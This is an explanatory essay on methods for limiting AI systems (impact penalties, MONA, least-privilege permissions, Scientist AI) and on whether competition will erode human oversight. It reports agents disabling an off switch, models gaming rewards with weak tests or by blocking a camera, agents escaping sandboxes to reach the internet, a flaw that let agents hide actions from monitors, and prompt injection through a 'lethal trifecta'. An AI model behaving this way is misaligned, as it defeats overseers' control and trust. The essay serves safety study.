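| Action | Energy saved | Average change | Reward at λ = 1 | Reward at λ = 2 | Reward at λ = 10 |
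|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cool the offices less | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | −2 |
| Switch off the cold room | 8 | 5 | 3 | −2 | −42 |

When $\lambda$ is 10 the program does nothing, at 2 it makes the harmless saving, and at 1 it ruins the vaccines. An owner who started with a high $\lambda$ and lowered it gradually would see the program begin to trim the office cooling just below 6, and could stop there. The program would not touch the cold room until $\lambda$ fell to about 1.1.

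In this example, one of the auxiliary goals happens to depend on the cold room, but Turner and his co-authors found that randomly chosen goals often worked in small grid worlds, apparently because many goals become harder when something breaks. One grid contained a switch that would turn the agent off. Agents penalised only for losing ability disabled the switch, but the full penalty, which also covers gains, prevented this because staying on would have increased the agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals. In 2020 Turner, Tadepalli and Neale Ratzlaff tried the method in SafeLife, a larger game full of growing patterns that an agent can easily wreck. With a single random auxiliary goal, the agent still completed its tasks and avoided many of the side effects, though it performed modestly worse.

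These penalties compare the world with a baseline, and every choice of baseline causes problems. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in tests with conveyor belts. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the system has a reason to prevent changes it should leave alone. In one test, a dish of sushi was moving towards a hungry customer, and the agent took it off the belt to stop it being eaten. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the system never acted, the system has a reason to undo its own good work. In another test, an agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt, then put it back to be smashed, because that is what would have happened without the agent.

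A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on, and it avoided both problems in the tests. It needs a forecast of later effects, or the system is not penalised for delayed harm, such as from lighting a slow fuse. Doing nothing is also not always a safe point of comparison, because a car travelling at 70 miles an hour would soon leave the road if its driver did nothing.

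Stuart Armstrong has raised the further problem that a system might build a second machine, free of the penalty, and let it do the damage. The tests gave agents no opportunity to do this. They support using the penalties to prevent accidental breakage in a small, well-understood setting, but they are weak evidence about systems that can write software or hire people.

### Limits on foresight

The vending agent that planned to make a competitor dependent on its supplies would have profited from the plan months later. In January 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), a method for removing that kind of incentive.

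Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the reward that follows it. MONA credits it only with

$$r_t + A(s_t, a_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $A$ is the approval of an overseer, who judges before the results are in whether the action looks like a good step. The overseer can look far ahead, but training never rewards the system for a long-term effect the overseer did not anticipate.

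Suppose a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program itself. An easy test gets an approval of 0.2 and leads to a reward of 1, because the code will certainly pass. A thorough test gets an approval of 0.8 and leads to an average reward of 0.6. Ordinary training on the later reward favours the easy test. MONA favours the thorough one because it uses approval to judge the choice of test.

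Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment much like this. With ordinary training, the model learned to write weak tests that its code could pass, and its measured reward rose while the quality of its code fell. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better. In a second experiment, a model assessed loan applications in two steps. Ordinary training taught it to pass hidden information about the applicant from the first step to the second, although that information was not supposed to influence the decision. MONA did not teach it to do this. In a third, a simple agent in a grid world had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. The agent with ordinary training blocked the camera with a box so that it could push in more, while the MONA agent pushed in only one.

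A system trained with MONA also loses any good long-term strategy that its overseer fails to recognise. If the commentator who took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake had been the overseer, a program trained this way would probably never have learned to play it. That would be a pity in Go, but the loss may be acceptable for a business agent with a bank account.

MONA doesn't help with cheating that earns its reward in a single step, such as code that looks up the right answer. It also stops working if the overseer waits to see the results before approving, because those results would then affect the reward. The experiments compared the methods under controlled conditions, which makes them good evidence about the mechanism, but the tasks were short and Farquhar and colleagues knew beforehand which cheats to look for.

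### Bounded services and narrow permissions

Engineers can limit a system's scope by giving it only one job. In a 2019 report on "comprehensive AI services", Eric Drexler argued that many such systems could together do anything a general agent could do, without any single system pursuing a goal of its own across the whole range of tasks. One service would translate documents, another would design circuits, and others would develop new services or test existing ones. Each would have a defined task, a budget of computing resources and a deadline.

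In the vending business, such a division would have one program forecast demand, a second propose prices, and a third draft emails to suppliers without access to the bank balance. No single program would have both an objective that favours cornering the market and the means to do it. Decisions would be slower and the owner would have more work, since somebody has to connect the programs and notice when their outputs conflict.

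The main objection is that services that are not agents can become one when connected. If the forecast feeds the pricing program, the prices feed the emails, and an automatic process adjusts all three to increase profit, the whole arrangement maximises profit even though none of its parts does. Drexler replied that people can decide how to combine services, and can have competing services propose and criticise plans before anyone acts. This is a fair answer as long as people keep making those decisions, but it means that safety has to be assessed for the whole arrangement rather than for each part.

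Companies that sell AI agents have mostly built general agents and restricted what those agents can access. Their methods come from computer security, where the principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the access its current job requires. A coding agent may be allowed to read only one folder on the disk. It may work inside a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer with limited network access. It may also have to ask a person before it deletes files, installs software or spends money.

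Unlike the penalties and rewards above, a permission sets a firm limit that doesn't depend on the agent's objective. A payment card capped at $50 a day cannot lose more than $18,250 in a year. But the limit is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for example, began with agents that were supposed to be taking a test.

Approval steps are weaker because they use up people's attention. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its requests. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, but a person who approves requests that often is unlikely to read each one carefully. Fixed limits on what the agent can do can replace many of these requests. When Anthropic put the agent in a sandbox, it reported 84% fewer permission requests in internal use.

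Permissions that are safe one at a time can also be dangerous together. The programmer Simon Willison describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to text written by strangers, and a way to send information out. A stranger can hide an instruction in a web page, and an agent with all three may follow it and email out the user's files. Removing any one blocks the attack, but an assistant that handles email needs all three to be very useful. Low-bandwidth oracles have the same problem, since checking each piece separately reveals little about the combination.

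### Scientist AI

The limits described so far assume a system that might pursue a goal. In February 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, and a dozen colleagues proposed building a system without goals. Their "Scientist AI" would have two parts. One would propose theories that could explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, whereas an ordinary language model learns to write similar sentences. Bengio and colleagues hope this would stop it from picking up the writers' goals.

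They also want to use it as a guardrail for other systems. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm by averaging over all the theories that fit the data:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, \mathcal{D}) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid \mathcal{D})\, P(\text{harm} \mid a, T)$$

Here $a$ is the proposed action, $\mathcal{D}$ the data and $T$ a theory. Suppose one theory has a 90% probability and implies a 0.1% chance of harm, while a rival has a 10% probability and implies a 50% chance. The weighted average is about 5%. If the owner sets the limit at 1%, the guardrail blocks the action. A system that used only the most probable theory would have allowed it.

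Averaging over every plausible theory takes far too much computation for any realistic problem, so a working version would have to approximate it with a neural network. The guarantees would then depend on how good the approximation is, especially for rare and unfamiliar actions. KataGo's misjudgement of rings of stones shows how badly a strong network can fail in such cases.

In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit called LawZero to develop the design, with about $30 million in initial funding. He told Fortune in January 2026 that he had become much more optimistic about a technical solution to the risks of AI. His optimism is weak evidence because he invented the design. Stronger evidence would be a trained system that gave honest probabilities where ordinary language models give agreeable or evasive answers, and that kept doing so as it became more capable.

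Anyone could build such a system into an agent. A short program could query it for the action most likely to raise profits, carry out that action, feed back the result and repeat. The loop would then pursue a goal even though the predictor has none. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Their guardrail partly addresses it, because the owner of the loop could have each action checked for harm before it is carried out. It can't restrain an owner who omits this check, so control over who may use the system, and for what, would still matter.

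### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it limits | Evidence or guarantee | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Acting without a person | None beyond the person's veto | A decision for every step | Users may be unable to judge the plan |
| Counterfactual oracle | Reward for influencing readers | Proof, small simulation | Hidden answers, few suitable questions | Assumes the system cares only about reward |
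| Low-bandwidth oracle | Possible answers | Every answer checked in advance | Very short answers | Safe answers may combine badly |
| Quantilizer | Strength of optimisation | Risk at most 1/q times the base rate | Gives up the best plans | Needs a trusted base, and risk accumulates |
| Impact penalty | Side effects | Grid worlds and SafeLife | Some performance | Choice of baseline |
| MONA | Reward for long-term effects | Three experiments | Good plans the overseer cannot recognise | Cheating within one step |
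| Bounded services | Range of tasks | Mainly an argument about design | Coordination | The whole may act as an agent |
| Permissions | Access to data, money and tools | A firm cap if the software enforces it | Less useful agents, interruptions | Faulty isolation, dangerous combinations |
| Scientist AI | Goals | Mainly theory | Heavy computation | Easy to put inside an agent |

The methods differ most in what they assume about the system. The counterfactual oracle, impact penalties and MONA all change what training or planning rewards, so they protect people only if the system responds to those rewards as intended. A spending cap or a fixed list of answers works regardless of what the system has learned. But a cap treats good and bad uses of $50 the same, while a well-chosen reward is meant to favour the good ones.

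A designer can use both kinds. Luo and colleagues' cooling system, for example, combined fixed limits on its settings with a very short planning horizon.

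## Whether economic and military pressure will remove the limits

Every method in that comparison has a disadvantage for a system's owner, such as lost time, lost money or a good plan that the limit rules out. An owner whose rivals drop a limit therefore has a reason to drop it too. Chalmers relied on this pressure when he predicted that people would leave the loop. A testable version of his prediction is that the share of a system's actions that a person approves beforehand will fall wherever the system would be faster or more profitable acting directly than advising a person.

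Chalmers gave no dates, so the fact that people are still in the loop today does not refute him. Better evidence against him would be a field where the system is reliable and letting it act directly would be advantageous, but people have kept their veto for many years.

### Why agents might beat tools

Gwern Branwen argued in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools because agents can act and because acting makes them more capable.

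The economic half of the argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes with one slow step. If a person's approval takes up a fraction $h$ of the total time, and the machine's part becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process becomes

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

times faster, which can never exceed $1/h$. In Gwern's example, human oversight accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, so no improvement to the program can more than double its speed. The table shows how the incentive changes if approval always takes 30 seconds.

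| Machine's time per step | Person's share of total time | Speed-up from removing the person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5% | 1.05 times |
| 30 seconds | 50% | 2 times |
| 1 second | 97% | 31 times |

The person works at the same speed in every row. Removing her becomes more attractive only because the machine has improved.

A person can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

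The other half of the argument is that a system learns more if it can choose its own data and computations. Suppose a program has to find the temperature at which a vaccine spoils, to within a thousandth of the possible range. It needs roughly a thousand test results if the temperatures are random, but only ten if it can choose each test, because it can then halve the remaining range every time. Gwern applies the same reasoning to choosing which part of an image to examine, how long to think about a problem and how to design the next network. One of his examples is AlphaGo's practice against itself.

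This half is weaker as an argument about power. A program can choose its own training examples without being able to spend money, and AlphaGo improved without acting on anything outside the game. Language models also gained most of their knowledge by predicting text they had not chosen. Companies have since added a lot of reinforcement learning, which supports Gwern's argument, but much of it takes place in test environments that a company can isolate. The economic argument gives a more direct reason to connect a system to the world. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, likewise says that AI companies are trying to build agents because customers want them and doing so makes business sense.

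### Why people might keep the limits

Dennett thought people could decline to build what is not worth having. According to Brockman's transcript, he said many possible AI projects would make more problems than they solved, and that the world already had plenty of conscious agents. This is persuasive about artificial colleagues, but plenty of people would like a car that drives itself while they read, and such a car doesn't need to be conscious or able to sign a contract. Dennett even expected demand to prevail over his view in one case. He predicted that care of the elderly would become the major market for AI, and that companies would make their machines seem human because lonely customers would want companions.

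Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give different reasons for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity, whose large effects took decades to appear. They also separate a system's capability from its power, and argue that people can keep limiting its power as its capability grows. In their newsletter, Normal Tech, they add that many of these limits lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. This is a good reply to fears about self-improving AI, but a weaker one to Chalmers, who expected the owners to remove the limits.

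Their evidence on the speed of adoption bears more directly on his prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that testing misses. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

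Liability also slows the change. The Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, repeats the essay's examples of aviation and self-driving cars, where it is clear who caused the harm and who must pay, so companies profit from being safe. It contrasts these with social media.

A small calculation shows how liability and reliability interact. Suppose an owner gains $g$ per decision by removing the person. The system makes a harmful error with probability $p$, the person would have caught a fraction $c$ of these errors, and each one costs the owner $L$. Removing the person pays if

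$$g > p\,c\,L$$

Suppose that removing the person who checks a system's decisions gains its owner \$2 per decision. The system makes one error in 10,000 decisions, each error does \$100,000 of damage, and the person catches 90% of errors. Removing her then adds \$9 of expected damage per decision, so an owner who must pay for all of it keeps her. An owner who pays only a tenth expects to lose 90 cents and removes her. If the error rate falls to one in 100,000, removing her pays even under full liability. On this reasoning, liability delays the transfer until a system is reliable enough, but does not prevent it. Chalmers's prediction could therefore be compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's, since he was predicting the direction of change and they are mostly predicting its speed.

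The essay *AI is not normal technology* objects that effects may be gradual only at first. In military competition, there is also no court to hold a government liable for its errors. Speaking in Brooklyn, Chalmers recalled that he had helped draw up 23 principles for AI at a conference, including one to avoid an arms race. He doubted that "this regulation from a seminar" would restrain the Americans and the Chinese. When he asked an audience at the West Point military academy about superintelligence, their attitude was that an American one would be better than a Chinese one.

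### From a motorway button to driverless taxis

Driving is the best test among Chalmers's own examples, because companies and regulators publish figures. The Tesla feature he described in 2019 still needed a driver. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has offered driverless rides in San Francisco since 2022 and in Los Angeles since 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). In November 2026 it operated in 15 American cities.

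Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from the state regulator's data that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026. Nearly half the miles its cars drove had no passenger.

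This strongly supports Chalmers. The car now handles city streets, which the 2019 feature could not, and no passenger approves its turns. But Waymo removed the driver completely inside a mapped area and then enlarged the area, rather than gradually giving the driver less to do. In Los Angeles the area covered 210 square miles before the November expansion, and passengers still could not ride to the main airport. In the terms used for AI systems generally, Waymo gave its cars a lot of power within a narrow scope.

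People also still do much of the work around the cars. Waymo employs remote staff who respond when a car requests help in a confusing situation. In Nashville, the ride-hailing company Lyft maintains, charges and cleans the cars. Sriram reports in *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end* that Lyft's finance chief told Reuters robotaxis would take "a long time" to reach a meaningful scale. He blamed hardware, regulation, operating problems and a public backlash against AI. Uber's plans fit that view. InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending* reports that Uber wants 700 robotaxis by the end of 2026 and 2,000 a year later, which is very few for a service with millions of riders.

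Waymo's safety record helps explain why regulators have let its fleet grow. The Los Angeles Times found that crashes involving Waymo taxis in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. About 80% of the crashes in 2026 caused no apparent injury, and fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious injury. Waymo's own figures show fewer crashes per million miles in each year since 2023. Some officials in San Diego have asked the state for more say over where and when the taxis may run.

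### Weapons and the talks about them

Militaries first stopped requiring human approval to fire weapons where people were too slow to be useful. Since 1980 the US Navy has fitted ships with Phalanx guns, which in automatic mode detect incoming missiles and fire at them without approval. Like Waymo's cars, the guns have a narrow scope, because each one defends a single ship against objects that move like missiles.

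Attack drones are becoming more autonomous because an enemy can jam the radio signal that an operator usually uses to steer them. A jammed drone is useless unless it can finish the attack alone. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that follow a target to impact after an operator has selected it. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that fighters in Libya had used Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had killed anyone in that mode.

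A person kept in the decision process may also have less to do. Gwern describes signs that the pace of American drone operations was leading human controllers to approve decisions without really reviewing them. He adds that by 2019, Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could audit only afterwards. American policy, last revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each shot.

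International talks on autonomous weapons have moved more slowly than the development of the weapons. A group of government experts has met in Geneva since 2017 under a UN convention on conventional weapons, but it works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty by 2026. In December 2024, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with Russia opposed, for a non-binding resolution to hold further consultations.

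This evidence supports Chalmers on the direction of change, but it is much weaker than the taxi figures. Armies do not publish the share of strikes that a person approves, and in most known cases an operator still chooses the target or the system operates in a very restricted setting.

### Radiologists who stayed

Medicine looks more like a counterexample to his view. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction.

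But the growing number of radiologists doesn't show how closely they check the programs, or that letting the programs act directly would have been profitable. Reading scans is only part of the job, and a hospital that relied on a program alone would face malpractice claims and medical device regulators. In the inequality above, $L$ is high and $p$ may not yet be low enough, so Chalmers can say that the test has not started.

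### How much independence agents get

Counting the companies that use AI agents would not test Chalmers's prediction, because a company can use agents and still have a person approve every action. Normal Tech makes a related complaint about AI adoption figures. It points out that in 2025, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

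In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new Claude Code users let the agent act without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have stopped approving each step and instead watch the agent and step in when needed, which works only if mistakes are visible and reversible. These users chose a coding tool made by one company, so the figures may not carry over to agents that handle payments or customers. Still, they show people giving up step-by-step approval within months of starting, with no military rival or regulator involved.

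OpenAI is the clearest case of a company moving the other way. In September 2026 it paused training of its most capable models and other work in which those models used tools. This was its second halt in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company said it expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged. President Trump, meanwhile, said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China.

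OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed these flaws and barred internet access during training.

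OpenAI gave up 11 days of work in a competitive market and kept a tighter limit afterwards, which is some evidence that competitive pressure does not always override safety limits. But OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in its internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

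A company is more likely to keep such a limit if its rivals accept it too. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree on a common ceiling for the capability of their models until they can monitor the models better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that no agreement or rule yet exists. The ceiling would also be hard to measure. Pachocki suggested, among other measures, how well a model predicts text, but companies use different test data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing that score.

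### Limits that returned after accidents

Trading firms let programs buy and sell without human approval because people were far too slow. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and automated trading is thought to have played a part. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. These did not prevent the trading firm Knight Capital from losing about \$440 million in 45 minutes in 2012, when faulty software sent out a flood of unintended orders.

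Driverless taxis had a similar accident. In August 2023 Waymo and its rival Cruise won approval for paid service at all hours in San Francisco. Days later a Cruise taxi collided with an emergency vehicle, as Interconnects' *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI* describes. That October another Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. Waymo kept its permits and continued to grow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect liability and regulation to work this way, but in this case they worked only after the pedestrian had been badly hurt.

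Regulators and companies set some limits without waiting for an accident. California required permits before any car drove without a person, regulators check medical devices before sale, and Google narrowed its cooling system's settings in advance. Most of these cases had an established regulator or an owner who would suffer the consequences of a failure. AI agents had neither to the same degree, and OpenAI set its strictest limits after its incidents.

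On speed, the evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor for machines that can injure people and Chalmers for software. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AlphaZero could learn from its own mistakes in hours, whereas self-driving cars needed more than two decades because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe. A coding agent is more like AlphaZero because it can practise on copies of software that nobody depends on. Its owners can therefore trust it with real work sooner, though such practice is weak evidence of what it will do with access to other people's systems.

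When limits returned, they rarely required a person to approve each decision. Circuit breakers stop the whole market, and OpenAI cut off its agents' internet access but let them keep working. Limits like these don't slow each step, so the pressure Gwern described affects them much less than it affects a human veto.

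## How passive AI differs from active AI, and where today's systems fall

Waymo's cars and the coding agents whose users stopped approving each step pursue goals that a person or company chose. Clark was more worried about AI that would form most of its own goals.

### One very general imperative

In the comment Brockman published alongside the debate, Clark wrote that active AIs start from "broad brush-strokes imperatives" and "spawn their own goals and sub-goals" as they act in an environment. His example was a machine built on active inference, Friston's theory that agents perceive and act to reduce the mismatch between what they predict and what they sense. Clark expected such a machine to have an *Umwelt*, the world as one kind of creature experiences it. He thought only machines like this might become conscious in a way people could recognise.

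Clark favours the imperative to minimise expected prediction error in embodied encounters with the world. An agent can reduce prediction error by changing its model to fit the world, which is roughly perception, or by changing the world to fit its model, which is action. On this theory, a woman reaching for a cup predicts how her arm would feel if it were moving, then removes the error by moving it.

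More specific goals follow from the general one. Suppose a robot's model predicts that its battery will stay above half. When the charge drops and the prediction starts to fail, the robot can make it true again by finding a socket. If a closed door is in the way, opening it becomes a subgoal, even though the designers wrote nothing about sockets or doors.

Such a robot would also take epistemic actions, which are meant to improve the agent's information. In Clark's example, someone walks into a dark room and flips the light switch in order to do something else there. Similarly, a robot might prod an unfamiliar object from several sides to learn its shape.

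### How an active inference agent chooses

Active inference agents compare plans by a quantity called expected free energy. Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference*, give the standard formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$G(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(o_t \mid \pi)\,\|\,C\big] + \mathbb{E}_{Q(s_t \mid \pi)}\big[H[P(o_t \mid s_t)]\big] \Big)$$

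Here $\pi$ is a plan of $T$ steps, $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$, and $s_t$ is the state of the world at that step, which the agent cannot see directly. $Q$ is the agent's predictions, and $C$ is its preferences, written as a probability distribution that gives preferred observations higher probabilities. The first term, risk, is the KL divergence between the observations the agent predicts and the ones it prefers. The second, expected ambiguity, uses the entropy $H$ to measure how poorly the observations would reveal the state of the world. The agent favours the plan with the lowest total.

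For a single step, the same quantity can take another form:

$$G = -\,\mathbb{E}[\ln C(o)] - I(s; o)$$

$I(s;o)$ is the information gain, or how much the agent expects to learn about the state of the world from the observation. In *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, an agent pursues both pragmatic value, which comes from getting preferred outcomes, and epistemic value, which comes from reducing uncertainty.

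A hypothetical robot can show how the value of information can outweigh a preference. The robot has a low battery and knows that one of two charging docks works, but not which one. It can spend the next minute under a weak solar panel, which will provide a small charge but no information about the docks. Or it can go and read an indicator light that shows "left" or "right" but provides no charge. Its preferences $C$ assign 0.4 to the small charge and 0.3 to each of the light's two readings, so it prefers the charge.

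The risk of taking the charge is $\ln(1/0.4)$, or 0.92. The robot expects the light to show each answer half the time, so the risk of reading the light is $\ln(0.5/0.3)$, or 0.51.

| Option | Risk | Expected ambiguity | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the solar charge | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Read an accurate light | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Read a light that is right 80% of the time | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
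| Read an accurate light when it already knows the answer | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |

The robot reads an accurate light, losing 0.29 in pragmatic value but gaining 0.69 in information. It takes the charge instead if it already knows which dock works, or if the light is right less than about 86% of the time.

A robot trained by ordinary reinforcement learning might also read the light, if it planned far enough ahead to see that doing so would soon lead it to the working dock. The active inference robot values the information for its own sake, even before it has worked out how to use it.

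Comparing plans this way takes a lot of computation. Paul and colleagues point out that an agent with eight possible actions that plans fifteen steps ahead would have about 35 trillion plans to score. They greatly reduce the work by planning backwards from the final step, but they tested this in simulated grid worlds.

### The case that passive models lack understanding

According to the 2024 paper that Clark wrote with Pezzulo and colleagues, generative AI and living organisms both build models that predict what comes next. But an organism stays alive by predicting and controlling the results of its own actions, so it keeps finding out where its model is wrong. According to the paper's highlights, which Bownds (2024) reprints in *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning suggests future direction*, this gives organisms a core understanding and "a sense of mattering"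 on which their later knowledge rests. A language model lacks this foundation because it learns from text that people wrote.

In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) illustrate the point with a robot asked to pass a cup carefully because it is fragile. A child has handled things and broken a few before learning the word "fragile". Developers usually build robots in the opposite order, starting with a language model and adding vision and movement. Animals also have needs such as food and warmth from the start, whereas developers usually add an AI system's goals later.

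One of the paper's examples is a roundworm with fewer than 400 neurons. Even when researchers held a worm still, the 109 neurons they recorded went through seven distinct patterns of activity, corresponding to movements such as crawling forwards, reversing and turning. The worm seems to have a largely ready-made model of its own movements, which contains little information about its surroundings. In larger animals, such built-in activity gradually comes to match the world as the animal acts.

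These examples show how animals acquire understanding, but they don't rule out other ways. The 2026 paper acknowledges that nobody knows whether mostly passive training will run into fundamental limits, and that passive and active learning may arrive at similar representations of some things, such as space. The question matters less for safety than for theories of meaning, because a system that has never understood what "fragile" means can still drop a cup. Dennett feared clueless machines that had authority anyway.

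### Language models that act on their own future data

In *Predictive Minds* (2023), Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov replied to the argument before it appeared in a 2024 journal issue. They agree that language models and organisms learn differently, but think the difference is one of degree and may mostly disappear.

Some researchers argue that a language model's outputs are already actions. People publish them on web pages, carry out the plans they suggest, feed them into other software and pick up ideas from them. Some of the resulting changes appear in public text that later models train on, so a model's predictions can affect the world and, through it, future training data.

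In 2023 this route was very slow. Developers trained a new generation about once a year, and the effects of the old model's actions mostly did not reach the new one. Kulveit and colleagues described three ways the loop could tighten. Model-written text could enter the next training set unfiltered, developers could train new models on users' conversations, or a model could learn continuously from users' responses. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit called the initial training of a language model a strange edge case of active inference, because the model receives input but does not act.

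Alec Tschantz commented that the loop is already closed in one sense. A model writes to its context window, the text it can currently see, and then reads the reply that a user or program adds there. A coding agent does this many times an hour as it runs tests, reads error messages and changes the code. But a model that learns within one task usually starts the next with its parameters unchanged.

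Kulveit and colleagues predicted that a tighter feedback loop would give models a drive to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody meant to make them more like agents. Ordinary training on text doesn't provide an incentive for this, because it rewards a model for predicting the text it is given and not for having made that text more predictable beforehand. Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest that developers could add the incentive by accident, for instance by keeping whichever versions of a model score best after months of use.

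The argument also depends on what "active inference" means. *The two conceptions of Active Inference* distinguishes two uses of the term: an architecture for building intelligent systems, and a theory of agency that describes agents however they were built. Clark was writing about machines with the architecture, while Kulveit and colleagues apply the theory to language models that were not built that way. Even if their description is correct, that alone would not show that these models form their own goals as Clark's machines would.

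### Who chooses an active system's preferences

Active inference agents do not get all of their goals from the environment either. Suppose the designer of the robot with the two docks changes its preferences in $C$ to 0.6 for the charge and 0.2 for each reading of the light. The formula stays the same, but the scores swap to 0.51 for the charge and 0.92 for an accurate light, so the robot takes the charge.

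Paul and colleagues acknowledge that either the modeller has to define an agent's preferences or the agent has to learn them. Their own rule for learning them is

$$c(o_t) \leftarrow (1 - \eta_t)\,c(o_t) + \eta_t\, e^{r_t}\, c(o_{t+1})$$

where $c(o_t)$ is how desirable an observation is and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. An observation becomes more desirable if a large reward $r_t$ comes with it or if it leads to something desirable. The agent therefore learns its preferences from a reward, and somebody has to decide what earns one.

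Good preferences also reduce how far ahead an agent has to plan. In one grid problem, an agent that preferred only the final square had to plan the whole eight-step route to find the best move. When its preferences also ranked the squares along the way, it needed to look only about four steps ahead. Ranking the squares is much like the reward shaping in the boat race, and a designer could make a similar mistake with it.

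An agent that only avoided surprises could sit in a dark, silent room, where almost nothing unexpected happens. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Clark answered this objection in 2012 by arguing that a real animal expects to eat and move about, so a room without food would soon surprise it a great deal. The reply works for animals because evolution gave them those expectations. An engineer would have to build them into a robot or arrange for the robot to acquire them.

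Some philosophers hope that the imperative to minimise expected free energy could belong to an agent in a way that a score at Go does not. *The Problem of Meaning* argues that this imperative could be an artificial agent's intrinsic norm, so that its surroundings would mean something to the agent itself. The paper also considers the objection that a simulated agent might only model autonomy, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence, and that real autonomy might require a material body. This objection bears on whether the agent has a point of view, which makes no difference to the damage a robot does when it breaks down a door to reach a socket.

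Clark's two kinds of AI therefore differ in how much their designers leave open. DeepMind defined exactly what counted as success for AlphaZero. The designer of an active inference machine specifies some preferences and a general rule for acting on them, and the machine learns most of its specific goals from experience.

### Passive systems that gather their own data

Pezzulo and colleagues (2026) call training passive if other people select the data rather than the learner gathering it. By that standard, AlphaZero's training was not passive, although DeepMind chose its objective.

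Systems with imposed objectives also take epistemic actions. Luo and colleagues' cooling controller sometimes tried settings with uncertain effects to find ways to save energy. An agent may explore simply because information helps it achieve its objective, without having a general drive to reduce prediction error.

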